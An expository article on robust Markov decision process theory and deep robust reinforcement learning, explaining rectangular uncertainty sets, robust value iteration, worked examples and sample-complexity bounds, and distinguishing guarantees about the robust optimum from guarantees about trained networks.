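# What robust Markov decision process theory guarantees, and what deep robust reinforcement learning delivers

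## Robust decision problems and three kinds of guarantee

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program learns to control a system by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward after each one, and shifting its behaviour towards whatever earned more. Engineers usually run the trials in a simulator because trials on a real machine are slow and sometimes break it. However, no simulator matches its machine exactly. Robust RL is the study of how to plan for this mismatch.

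The theory of robust reinforcement learning (RL) rests on the robust Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the designer knows only that the transition probabilities lie in a given set, and judges each policy by its worst case over that set. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Moos, Hansel and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to the 1970s, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) dates the field's active period from the mid-2000s. In practice, deep robust RL trains neural networks on objectives taken from the theory, using sampled data and a fixed amount of computing time. Papers often present both theorems and trained networks, and it takes care to work out how much the theorems imply about the networks.

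### A decision problem with a known model

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard way to describe a task such as keeping a pole upright on a moving cart. The pole is hinged to the top of the cart, and a controller pushes the cart left or right along a short track. The state s is everything that matters about the present, which here means the position and speed of the cart and the angle and turning speed of the pole. The action a is the push. The transition model P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′, which depends on the past only through the current state and action. The reward r is a number for each step, such as 1 while the pole stands and 0 once it has fallen.

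The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward t steps away counts γ to the power t. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps off has about 37 per cent of its face value. A policy π is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Its return under a model P is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

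$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\ \big|\ \pi,P\,\big]$$

The value function V(s) is the same quantity when the process starts in state s. A policy that never drops the pole has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and one that always drops it after fifty steps has a value of about 39.5.

The best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation, one line for each state:

$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

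The value of a state is what the best action earns now plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. The unknown V appears on both sides of the equation, but when the number of states is modest, a computer can find it by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. This works because each pass is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two guesses by a fixed factor. In each state, the optimal policy then takes the action that attains the maximum. This method needs a table with one entry per state. For the cart and pole, a grid with a hundred cells for each of the four numbers already has a hundred million entries, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network in place of the table.

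### The robust objective

The Bellman equation takes P as given. Suppose instead that the designer knows the pole's length only to within a few centimetres, and the friction in the track only roughly. Each combination of length and friction produces its own transition model. Together these models form the uncertainty set, written $\mathcal{U}$ here, and the reference model at its centre, usually the simulator as shipped, is the nominal model. The robust objective is

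$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\ R(\pi,P)$$

This reads from the inside out. The first search finds, for each policy, the model in the set under which it earns least, and the return under that model is the policy's worst-case return. The second search finds the policy with the highest worst-case return. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls these the inner problem and the outer problem. The order matters because the worst model can differ between policies: one that pushes hard may do worst with a short pole, and a gentle one with a long pole. Choosing the most difficult pole in advance and tuning a controller for it therefore solves a different problem.

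Many authors describe the formula as a game in which one player picks the policy and an adversary responds with the model under which that policy performs worst. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, calls this adversary nature. Much of the theory also assumes that the adversary can choose separately for each state and action. This assumption, called rectangularity, keeps the calculation manageable.

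A small example from Grand-Clément shows how the robust answer can differ from the ordinary one. From a start state, one of two actions leads to a good state that pays 1 and the other leads to a bad state that pays nothing; either way the process then returns to the start. The uncertainty set holds just two models, which swap the roles of the actions. With γ = 0.9, a policy that always takes the same action earns about 4.74 under one model and zero under the other. A policy that tosses a fair coin earns about 2.37 under both. The coin toss is optimal for neither model on its own, yet among policies without a memory it wins on the robust objective. (A policy with a memory could do better, by noticing where its first move led.)

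The objective is to maximize the lowest return across all models in the set. This guarantees no minimum return for models outside the set, and it can greatly reduce average performance in exchange for a small increase in the minimum. Moos and colleagues warn that when the nominal model represents the real system reasonably well, an ordinary policy may perform better on that system than a robust one.

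### How a neural policy gets trained

In deep RL the policy is a neural network, the actor, whose adjustable weights θ determine the probability of each action in each state. A second network, the critic, estimates the value function. The actor takes an action, the simulator returns a reward and a next state, and the program computes the temporal-difference error

$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

which compares what just happened with what the critic had predicted. Say the critic valued the current state at 80, the push earned 1, and the critic values the resulting state at 70. With γ = 0.99, δ comes to 1 + 69.3 − 80 = −9.7, so the push was a poor one. The program lowers the critic's estimate for the earlier state and changes the actor's weights to make that push less likely there. In the notation of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which traces the two-part design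 to a 1983 pole-balancing program, the actor's weights move by a small step in the direction δ ∇ log π(a | s). The loop repeats until the training budget runs out.

In this loop, the Bellman equation is only what *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a "guiding equation". A network replaces the table, sampled transitions replace the sum over next states, and the target for each update includes the critic's own current estimate, with its errors. The critic can therefore misestimate the value of the policy it is evaluating. According to *Reliable Policy Iteration* (2025), this is why the classical guarantee of steady improvement from one policy to the next no longer holds once an approximator replaces the table.

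Adversarial robust training adds another learner, which is rewarded when the policy does badly. Moos and colleagues sort the designs by what the adversary controls: the transition probabilities, external forces on the body, the policy's actions, or its observations. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest scheme for changing the transition model before proposing its own. Training alternates between adjusting the policy's weights to raise the return and adjusting the model's weights to lower it, with a penalty that discourages the model from straying too far from the data. This resembles the max–min formula, but the formula takes its minimum over every model in the set, while training uses whatever model the adversary has reached after a finite number of updates from its starting point,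 so a policy can look robust during training because its adversary was weak.

Domain randomization has no adversary. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) trained a robot arm entirely in simulation to push a puck to a target. It randomized 95 simulator parameters, including the mass of each link, the friction of the puck and the height of the table. Most were drawn at the start of each episode and then held fixed, but sensor noise and the delay between actions varied from step to step. The critic received the true parameter values during training, while the actor had to rely on a memory of recent states and actions. The method is popular partly because it is easy to add. *Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots* (2023) describes it as ordinary RL plus one random draw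 per episode.

Domain randomization maximises the average return over the random draws, and *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) distinguishes it from robust RL for that reason. With ten equally likely models, for example, one policy might earn 100 under nine of them and nothing under the tenth, while another earns 80 under all ten. Domain randomization favours the first policy, whose average return is 90, and the robust objective favours the second, whose worst-case return is 80. Randomized training may well produce a network that copes with most conditions, and may even produce a good worst case, but its objective does not optimise the worst case.

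### Three statements about robustness

Write π* for a policy that exactly solves the robust objective and R* for its worst-case return. Researchers who say they have a guarantee of robustness may mean any of these:

- Guarantee about the objective: for every model in the uncertainty set, π* earns at least R*, and no policy whatever has a higher worst-case return.
- Guarantee about the algorithm: for every problem that meets the stated assumptions, the algorithm's output after n samples is, with high probability, within a stated error of the robust optimum.
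- Certificate for the network: for these particular weights, and for every model or disturbance in the set the check covers, the controller's behaviour stays within a computed bound.

The statement about the objective covers all policies and all models. It doesn't involve computation, so it holds whether or not anyone has found π*.

The guarantee about the algorithm covers a range of problems and the randomness of the sample, and its usefulness depends on its assumptions and the size of the error. In *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning*, Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025) are unusually clear about the scope of their result. Their bound covers value estimates that are linear in fixed features, and they describe their neural-network experiment as outside the theory. They also tabulate related work by type of guarantee. One result in the table is convergence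 to a stationary point, where the updates settle, which need not be the robust optimum. Another has a proof for its tabular version but only experiments for its neural version.

A certificate covers a range of conditions for one fixed set of network weights, but it does not show how close the network is to optimal. A network might be certified to return at least 40 when the optimum, R*, is 90. It would be a mediocre controller, but someone could rely on that minimum. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) points out that such checks depend on the network's architecture, the model of the system and the complexity of the perturbations.

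Testing provides none of these guarantees. Suppose a tester accurately measures the network's expected return under a thousand models from the set. The lowest of these returns is an upper bound on the network's worst-case return, because an untested model could give a lower one. The tests can therefore disprove a claimed lower bound if any measured return falls below it, but they can't establish one.

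### From "the optimum is robust" to "this network is robust"

When papers shift from one claim to another, their theorems are rarely false. Chen and colleagues study policies trained from logged data, and their test tasks include controlling a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber that confines hot plasma for fusion research. Their method learns a model of the environment from the data, surrounds it with an uncertainty set, and trains the policy for the worst model in that set. They describe this intuitively as a way of "ensuring robust deployment performance". Their bound applies to an optimal solution of this max–min problem and assumes that the real environment lies in the uncertainty set with high probability. Shortly afterwards, they add that the problem "needs to be well solved" to obtain the guarantee.

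The paper does state the condition, but about a page away from the sentence that a hurried reader will remember. The performance bound applies to the optimal policy for this objective, so training the network on the objective isn't enough to show that the network has the bound. That would also take evidence that training got close to the optimum, which is missing. The convergence result that Chen and colleagues cite for their family of update rules doesn't supply it, because that result concerns a local equilibrium, reached from a starting point close enough to it, while the bound concerns a global optimum. Their network may still perform well under disturbance, but that has to be tested by experiments on the network, which they also ran.

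Whether a guarantee covers the robust optimum or the trained policy affects how much margin an engineer leaves on real equipment. A policy learned under ideal conditions can "fail catastrophically" after small changes to its environment, according to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and Moos and colleagues note that even a slight deviation in mass or friction can decide between success and failure. Peng and colleagues mention that neural policies also exploit quirks of the simulator to produce behaviour that no physical machine can reproduce. Suppose a factory installs an arm whose uncertainty set covers loads of up to two kilograms, and the manual cites a proof that the robust optimum handles all of them. The network in the arm may still drop a load of 1.7 kilograms without contradicting the proof, because the network's policy is not the robust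 optimum.

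## Proofs for exact solutions in finite problems

Robustness proofs usually start from a finite problem, where a computer can hold every state and action in a table. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) proved the main theorems for an adversary that picks the worst case separately for each pair of state and action. Wiesemann et al. (2013) proved versions under a weaker assumption. Grand-Clément, whose notes put these results into one notation, traces the model to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. The theorems show that if the uncertainty set has the right shape, some optimal robust policy needs no memory and works from every starting state. A computer can find it with a loop much like the one that solves an ordinary MDP.

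### Rectangular uncertainty sets

Each model in an uncertainty set is a table with one row for each state-action pair, and each row lists the probabilities of the next states. Rectangularity is a condition on which rows can appear together in one model.

An uncertainty set is sa-rectangular if it contains every table that one can build by choosing each row freely from that row's own candidates. Writing $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ for the candidate rows at state s and action a, this means

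$$\mathcal{U}=\prod_{(s,a)}\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$$

In an s-rectangular set, the rows for two actions in the same state may depend on each other, but the rows for different states may not. Every sa-rectangular set is therefore also s-rectangular. The name comes from the rectangle, in which x and y can each take any value in their own interval, whereas in a disc a large x rules out a large y.

Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2020), in *Partial Policy Iteration for L_1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain the difference between sa-rectangular and s-rectangular sets by timing. The adversary picks the next-state probabilities after it sees the action if the set is sa-rectangular, and before it sees the action if the set is s-rectangular.

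The cart and pole from the previous section satisfy neither condition, because the pole's length is a single number that affects every row of the table. If the designer knows that the length lies between 45 and 55 centimetres, each model in the uncertainty set uses one length in that range for every state. The smallest rectangular set around it also includes a model in which the pole is 45 centimetres long when it leans left and 55 when it leans right. Sets estimated from data are often rectangular by construction, because the analyst counts the transitions for each state and action and lets each row deviate from its observed frequencies by its own margin.

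### The robust Bellman operator

For an sa-rectangular set, the robust Bellman operator T turns a table of values v into a new table:

$$(Tv)(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{U}_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big]$$

The robust Bellman equation differs from the ordinary one only in taking a minimum over the transition rows in the uncertainty set. Suppose the nominal row for some action gives probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three next states, for which the reward plus the discounted value is 100, 80 and 20. The nominal average is 86. If the set allows the absolute changes in the row's probabilities to add up to at most 0.2, the worst row moves 0.1 of probability from the best next state to the worst, and the average drops to 78.

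Sets of this kind, which limit the sum of absolute changes, are called L1 sets, and their worst row is the solution of a small linear program. The computer must solve this program for every state on every pass. Ho and colleagues note that the running time of general-purpose solvers can grow with roughly the fourth power of the number of states. The running time of their own specialised method grows only slightly faster than linearly.

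The proof that T is a contraction takes a few lines. Let v and w be two tables of values, and let d be the largest difference between them in any state, so that v(s′) ≤ w(s′) + d everywhere. Since the probabilities in a row p sum to 1,

$$\sum_{s'}p(s')\,[r+\gamma v(s')]\ \le\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,[r+\gamma w(s')]+\gamma d$$

This holds for every row and every action, so it still holds after taking the smallest average over rows and then the largest of those minima over actions. Therefore (Tv)(s) ≤ (Tw)(s) + γd. Swapping v and w gives the same bound in the other direction, so the two new tables differ by at most γd in any state. Because γ is below 1, T has exactly one fixed point v\*, a table with Tv\* = v\*, and applying T repeatedly converges to v\* from any starting table.

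This argument does not require rectangularity. For any uncertainty set, we can let $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ contain every row that appears at (s, a) in some model, and the resulting T is still a contraction. Robust value iteration therefore converges for any uncertainty set, but rectangularity matters for whether its limit v\* is the correct robust value.

### Why the fixed point is the robust optimum

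Assume the set is closed, so the minima exist. Let π\* be the policy that takes, in each state, an action that attains the maximum in Tv\*.

Under every model in the set, π\* has an expected return of at least v\*(s) from state s. In one step of π\*, the expected value of the reward plus γv\* at the next state is at least the minimum over candidate rows, which equals v\*(s). The same inequality applies at every later state, so after n steps the remaining v\* term has weight γⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

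It remains to show that no policy has a better worst case. Let P\* be the model made up of the rows that attain the minimum for each state and action. If the set is sa-rectangular, P\* belongs to it. Under P\*, v\* satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation, so no policy can earn more than v\*, even one that remembers past states and actions. Every policy's worst-case return is therefore at most v\*, and π\* is optimal from every starting state. It is also stationary and deterministic, so it picks the same action on every visit to a state.

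Only the second half of the proof needs rectangularity. If the set is not rectangular, π\* still guarantees a return of at least v\*, but P\* may lie outside the set. In that case, v\* may be far below what a better policy could guarantee.

With an s-rectangular set the adversary commits before it sees the action, so a random choice of action can help. The operator then searches over action probabilities:

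$$(Tv)(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\ \min_{P_s\in\mathcal{U}_s}\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P_s(s'\mid a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big]$$

Here the theorem also requires the set to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Convexity allows the order of the maximum and minimum in each state to be exchanged, which gives the model P\* needed for the proof. Some optimal policy is again stationary, but it may have to be random. In a two-state problem with whole-number rewards, Grand-Clément finds that the optimal policy takes one of the actions with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. This number can't be written exactly as a fraction, so in practice algorithms stop at an approximation.

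### Robust value iteration

The algorithm starts from any table and applies T repeatedly. After n sweeps the largest error is at most γ to the power n times the initial error. To cut the error a thousandfold at a discount of 0.99, n must satisfy

$$0.99^{\,n}\le\frac{1}{1000},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 1000}{-\ln 0.99}\approx\frac{6.908}{0.01005}\approx 687.3$$

That makes 688 sweeps. At a discount of 0.9 it takes 66.

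Accurate values don't guarantee an equally accurate policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the first table is all zeros, the initial error at γ = 0.99 is at most 100, and 688 sweeps bring it down to 0.1. But a policy that picks its actions from a table with error ε loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ), which is 198ε at this discount, or 19.8 in the example. The real loss may be much smaller, but using this bound to guarantee a policy within 0.1 of the optimum takes 1,214 sweeps. The program can also check the table's accuracy as it runs, because if one sweep changes no entry by more than ε(1 − γ), the table is within ε of v\*.

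A related method, robust policy iteration, alternates between computing the worst-case values of the current policy and improving that policy. Ho and colleagues report that it has the same theoretical rate and tends to be faster when the discount is close to 1, but each evaluation requires solving a large linear program, which restricts the method to small problems.

The evaluation step is useful by itself because, on a rectangular set, it can compute the worst-case return of any stationary policy to any accuracy. Once the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the candidate rows and its reward is the policy's loss. For a small table, we can therefore obtain all three guarantees from the previous section: a theorem about the optimum, an error bound for the algorithm, and a certificate for the policy it produces. These guarantees require an accurate minimum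 over each set of rows and a table that can store any values. One or both conditions fail when we use sampled data or approximate value functions.

### One problem with four answers

The example with a start state, a good state and a bad state shows how much the shape of the set can matter. Let p be the probability that the first action leads to the good state. The second action leads there with probability 1 − p. A stationary policy that takes the first action with probability x then reaches the good state with probability

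$$q=xp+(1-x)(1-p)$$

The process visits the good or the bad state at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, and only the good state pays 1. With γ = 0.9 the return is

$$q\,(\gamma+\gamma^3+\gamma^5+\cdots)=q\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}=q\cdot\frac{0.9}{0.19}\approx 4.74\,q$$

When the model is known, the policy always takes the first action if p is 1 and the second if p is 0. In both cases, q = 1 and the return is 4.74.

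**p is either 0 or 1, and the policy has a memory.** The policy tosses a coin for its first move. It lands in the good state half the time, but wherever it lands, it now knows which model holds, and it chooses correctly ever after. The return is

$$\tfrac12\gamma+\gamma^3+\gamma^5+\cdots=0.45+\frac{0.729}{0.19}\approx 4.29$$

No policy can guarantee more, because any first move reaches the good state exactly half the time when averaged over the two models, and no later visit can yield more than 1.

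**p can be anything from 0 to 1, but stays fixed.** The coin toss gives q = ½ whatever p is, for a return of 2.37. Memory no longer helps, because the set now includes p = ½, where both actions lead to the good state half the time and every policy has a return of 2.37. Adding models that all lie between the two extremes has therefore lowered the best guaranteed return from 4.29 to 2.37.

The adversary picks the worst case for each action separately. It can use p = 0 for the first action and p = 1 for the second, so both actions lead to the bad state and every policy earns 0.

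No single value of p produces this last model. If a designer has only the two original models in mind but runs the sa-rectangular version of robust value iteration, it will correctly compute a worst-case return of 0 for every policy over the enlarged set. All actions tie, so the program might return "always take the first action", which also has a worst-case return of 0 over the original two models. The designer would not learn from this result that, over those two models, choosing actions by coin toss guarantees 2.37 and a policy with memory guarantees 4.29.

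### What fails without rectangularity

The two-model set above is s-rectangular, since p affects only the rows at the start state. Its optimal policy needs memory because the set isn't convex. Sets that aren't rectangular can require memory even when they are convex. For example, suppose the first action gives two tries at reaching the good state, each succeeding with probability p, and the second gives two tries, each succeeding with probability 1 − p. The value of p is the same at every try and can be anything from 0 to 1. A stationary policy succeeds at most half the time in the worst case, because one action always fails when p is 0 and the other always fails when p is 1. A policy with memory can estimate p from its own results and settle on the better action, which succeeds at least three quarters of the time. With a discount factor close enough to 1, this gain outweighs what the policy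 loses while learning.

There may also be no policy that is best for every initial state distribution. Grand-Clément shows this with a one-step problem in which two states, A and B, share a parameter p between 0 and 1. In state A, the best action gives an expected reward of 1 − p. In state B, the first action gives 0 and the second gives 2p − 1.

- If the process starts in B, the worst p for the second action is 0, where it pays −1. The policy should always take the first action.
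- If the process starts in A or B with equal probability, a policy that always takes the first action in B has a worst case of 0, at p = 1. Tossing a coin in B guarantees ¼, because a p that hurts the policy in B now helps it in A.

The right behaviour in B therefore depends on whether the process might have started somewhere else. A policy with memory can be optimal for every fixed starting state, since its actions can depend on where the process began. But there may be no policy that is also optimal for every random start.

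Even evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard, or at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Computer scientists generally expect that no fast method solves all instances of such a problem. Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from Goh and co-authors, uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a round trip along given one-way roads can visit every town exactly once.

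The proof turns the map into a robust MDP. The towns are the states, there is only one action, and the process earns 1 whenever it is in the home town. The adversary chooses the probabilities of following each road, and wants to keep the traveller away from home. One constraint limits it: the probabilities of the roads into each town must sum to 1, just as the probabilities of the roads out of it do. It follows that the average time between visits home can't exceed the number of towns, n, and that the return can't fall below

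$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^n}$$

The adversary can reach this bound if and only if the round trip exists. With ten towns and γ = 0.9, the worst-case return is 1.54 if the trip exists and higher otherwise, so a fast way to compute worst-case returns would also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem. The set is not rectangular because the constraint on incoming roads links the rows of different towns. Without that constraint, the adversary would face an ordinary MDP again.

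NP-hardness concerns a whole class of sets, and some members of the class may be easier. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies sets that put a single limit on the total deviation of the whole table from the nominal one. It argues that an earlier hardness proof by Wiesemann and co-authors doesn't apply to these sets, because that proof needs a set with many separate linear constraints. It also develops an evaluation method that outperforms brute-force search in its experiments. The problem could still be hard even if that proof doesn't apply, and the paper calls these sets only "potentially tractable".

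### Rectangularity is close to necessary, and it costs something

There is little room for a different assumption that would let a general-purpose method keep the fast algorithm and drop the unrealistic models. Grand-Clément proves that if an uncertainty set is closed and convex, and the fixed point of the s-rectangular operator gives the correct robust value for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount, then the set must be s-rectangular.

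The proof uses only one-step problems (γ = 0). The operator takes the minimum in each state separately, so its total is right only if one model in the set is worst in every state. Suppose the set lacks some combination of rows that a rectangular set would contain. Because the set is convex, a linear function separates it from the missing combination. The proof converts this function into rewards for which no single model is worst in every state, so the operator's answer is wrong.

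A companion theorem concerns policies that are optimal from every starting state. With at least two states and two actions, if a closed convex uncertainty set allows such a policy for every choice of rewards and discount factor, then the set is also s-rectangular.

Both theorems quantify over all reward functions, but an engineer usually has only one. Grand-Clément points out that several non-rectangular sets keep good properties when the reward doesn't depend on the next state. The theorems rule out a general method based on this operator for non-rectangular sets, but a particular non-rectangular problem may still be exactly solvable.

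In non-rectangular problems, the robust Bellman operator T still exists and is still a contraction, but its fixed point may be the value of a different problem, one that uses the smallest rectangular set containing the original uncertainty set. Kumar and colleagues describe non-rectangular problems as lacking a contractive robust Bellman operator, which is not strictly correct.

Kumar and colleagues measure the enlargement by comparing volumes. A disc fills 79 per cent of the square around it, but a ten-dimensional ball fills only about 0.25 per cent of the cube around it. For the balls they study, the share shrinks exponentially with the number of states if the enclosing set is s-rectangular, and with the number of state-action pairs if it is sa-rectangular. Most of the extra volume lies near the corners, where many rows are far from nominal at once. Such a combination is unlikely if the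 errors are independent.

This is a good reason to suspect that rectangular sets are too pessimistic, but a set's volume doesn't determine how much the guaranteed return falls. Adding models doesn't lower the guarantee unless at least one is worse for the policy than every model already in the set, and one such model can be enough to eliminate it. In the three-state example, allowing a separate p for each action lowered the guaranteed return from 2.37 to 0. This matters for deep RL because its benchmarks usually vary a few physical parameters that all states share, so their uncertainty sets aren't rectangular.

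### An adversary that fixes one model, and one that keeps changing it

So far the adversary has chosen one model and kept it, which suits a robot arm whose friction is unknown but constant. A drone in gusty wind faces changing conditions, so one might instead let the adversary choose a new model from the set at every step.

On an sa-rectangular set, the two adversaries lead to the same robust value, and the same stationary policy is optimal against both. The first half of the proof above used only the fact that each step's row came from the set, so π\* still achieves v\* when the rows change over time. An adversary that may change the model can also keep it at P\*, so no policy can guarantee more than v\*. The same holds for s-rectangular sets that are closed and convex.

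In the three-state example with p equal to 0 or 1, the distinction is worth almost half the return. Against a fixed p, memory raised the guaranteed return to 4.29. Once the adversary can change p on each visit to the start state, the last outcome is no guide to the next one, and the best guarantee is 2.37 again. (That assumes it commits before it sees the action. If it sees the action first, the guarantee is 0.)

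More generally, Grand-Clément shows that if the adversary can choose new probabilities at each step after seeing the current state, any uncertainty set gives stationary policies the same values as its rectangular enlargement. Assuming rectangularity is therefore accurate when the system's probabilities can change arbitrarily within the set, but pessimistic when they are fixed but unknown.

The middle case is an adversary that can change the model but must pick the whole table before it sees the current state. Here a set that isn't rectangular can give very different answers. In one of Grand-Clément's examples there are two states and one action, and the process earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. A single number λ, between 0 and 1, is the probability that the next state is the first one, whatever the current state. The process starts in the first state. With a fixed λ, the probability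 of staying put is λ on the first step and λ² + (1 − λ)² on every later one, so at γ = 0.9 the return is

$$\lambda+9\,\big(\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2\big)$$

This is smallest at λ = 17/36, where it equals 4.99. An adversary that alternates between λ = 0 and λ = 1 moves the process at every step and reduces the return to 0. A certificate of 4.99 would therefore be correct for every fixed model in this set but would guarantee nothing if λ could vary. The best policy against this kind of adversary may also have to change over time. In a four-state example with γ = ½, such a policy guarantees 5/16, while the best stationary policy guarantees 3/10.

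### How badly an ordinary policy can do

Robust methods are needed because the optimal policy for the nominal model is not always nearly robust. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2022) proves that there is a robust MDP in which, for discount factors γ close enough to 1, this policy's worst-case return is below the robust optimum by at least c/(1 − γ), where c is a positive constant. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can fall short by more than 1/(1 − γ), so the nominal policy's shortfall can be within a constant factor of the largest possible.

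A simple example has a gap of this size. A factory must choose permanently between two machines. The safe one yields a reward of 0.8 at every step. The other yields 1 at every step under the nominal model, but the uncertainty set allows any probability that it arrives broken and yields nothing. At γ = 0.99 the nominal returns are 80 and 100, so an ordinary planner chooses the second machine, whose worst-case return is 0. A robust planner chooses the safe machine, whose worst-case return is 80.

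The theorem gives the gap only "in order", so the constant may be small. If the set caps the probability of a broken machine at 0.3, the second machine's worst case is 70 and the gap is only 10. This smaller gap equals 0.1/(1 − γ), so it grows at the same rate as the larger one when γ approaches 1. The theorem also shows only that one bad problem exists. In many other problems the nominal policy is already robust, so robust planning gains nothing. The result is a reason to check the nominal policy's worst case, but it doesn't show how that check will turn out on a given machine.

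### The real system must lie in the set

Every guaranteed return above is a minimum over the uncertainty set, and it applies to a real system only if the system's own transition model belongs to that set. (If the system changes over time, then each step's probabilities must come from the set, and the guarantee must be one that covers a changing model.)

When the designer builds the set from data, it contains the true model only with some probability. Grand-Clément includes the resulting bound as an exercise. The robust policy achieves its guaranteed return on the true system with at least the probability that the set contains the true model, so a set with 95 per cent coverage gives a guarantee with 95 per cent confidence. This coverage has to hold for the whole table at once. If the table has a thousand state-action pairs and the designer uses a simple bound that adds up the chances of error,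 each row needs 99.995 per cent coverage. Collecting more data shrinks the margins, but without more data the designer has to widen them to reach this coverage, which tends to lower the guaranteed return.

A larger uncertainty set cannot correct every mismatch between the model and the real system. If a motor responds to commands after a delay and the state leaves out the commands still waiting, the next state depends on more than the current state and action. No transition table over those states describes the motor correctly, so even a set containing every possible table would not contain the real system.

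The three-state example shows that a guarantee can fail when the uncertainty set is too narrow. Suppose the designer believes that p lies between 0.9 and 1. The robust policy always takes the first action, and its guaranteed return is 0.9 × 4.74, or about 4.26. Allowing values down to 0.7 would leave the policy unchanged and lower the guarantee to 3.32. If the true p is 0.6, the policy earns 2.84, which is less than either guarantee.

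## Proofs for sampled data and approximate value functions

Robust value iteration requires known nominal transition probabilities, but a simulator only returns next states, so a learning program has to estimate the probabilities from samples. If the table of values is too large to fill, the program also has to approximate the values. The theorems for sampled tables are sharp, but those for approximate values rely on conditions that exclude most of the mismatch an engineer worries about, or that nobody knows how to check for a neural network.

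### Learning a table from samples

*The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) analyses the most direct method. For every state and action, the program draws N next states from the simulator and counts how often each one comes up. It uses these frequencies as the nominal row, places an uncertainty set of a chosen shape and radius around it, and runs robust value iteration. With S states and A actions, this takes N × S × A samples.

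One of the two shapes they study uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in a row. (The L1 limit of 0.2 in the previous section's example is a total variation radius of 0.1.) The other uses the chi-squared divergence, which squares the relative change in each probability:

$$\chi^2(P,P^0)=\sum_{s'}P^0(s')\left(1-\frac{P(s')}{P^0(s')}\right)^2$$

Write σ for the radius in both cases, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. For total variation, with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy has a worst-case return within ε of the robust optimum from every starting state, provided that

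$$NSA\ \ge\ \frac{C\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\max\{1-\gamma,\ \sigma\}\,\varepsilon^2}\ \log\frac{SAN}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta}$$

where C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified.

Papers in this area call a policy near-optimal if its worst-case return is within ε of the best possible, and a method near-optimal if no other method could find such a policy with far fewer samples. Shi and colleagues prove both for total variation. For small ε, they construct two problems so alike that any method using fewer samples than a similar formula gives has at least a one-in-eight chance of missing by more than ε on one of them.

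"With high probability" accounts only for randomness in sampling, not for whether the uncertainty set contains the real machine's dynamics.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the formulas give these figures for ε = 1 at γ = 0.99:

| Problem | Formula | Samples per state and action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary MDP | 1/(1 − γ)³ | 1,000,000 |
| Total variation, σ = 0.1 | 1/((1 − γ)²σ) | 100,000 |
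| Chi-squared, σ = 1 | 1/(1 − γ)⁴ | 100,000,000 |

So a robust policy can take a tenth of the ordinary data or a hundred times as much, depending on the shape of the set. (For chi-squared sets, the upper and lower bounds match only when σ is near 1.)

The saving under total variation arises because the adversary shortens the horizon, which leaves less to learn. At every step, this adversary may send the process to the worst state in the table with probability σ. On the cart and pole with σ = 0.1, it can make the pole fall with a probability of 10 per cent per step, whatever the controller does. If a fallen pole earns nothing from then on, the largest robust value satisfies V ≤ 1 + 0.99 × 0.9 × V, so it is at most 9.2, compared with an ordinary maximum of 100. An error of 1 is therefore much larger relative to the maximum. If the tolerance shrinks in proportion, from 1 to 0.092, the formula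 gives about 12 million samples, twelve times the ordinary figure.

A chi-squared adversary can make rare transitions much more likely, but it can't add new ones. With σ = 1, it can raise a probability of 0.0001 to about 0.0101. If a program samples the row a thousand times, there is a 90 per cent chance that this transition never appears in the samples, and the estimated set then excludes it.

These results all assume that the program can put the simulator in any state and take any action, any number of times. That is often possible in software but not on a physical robot. Shi and colleagues also extend their bounds to a fixed log of past data in which every state-action pair makes up at least a share μ of the samples. The factor SA then becomes 1/μ, so the bound is infinite if any pair is missing from the log.

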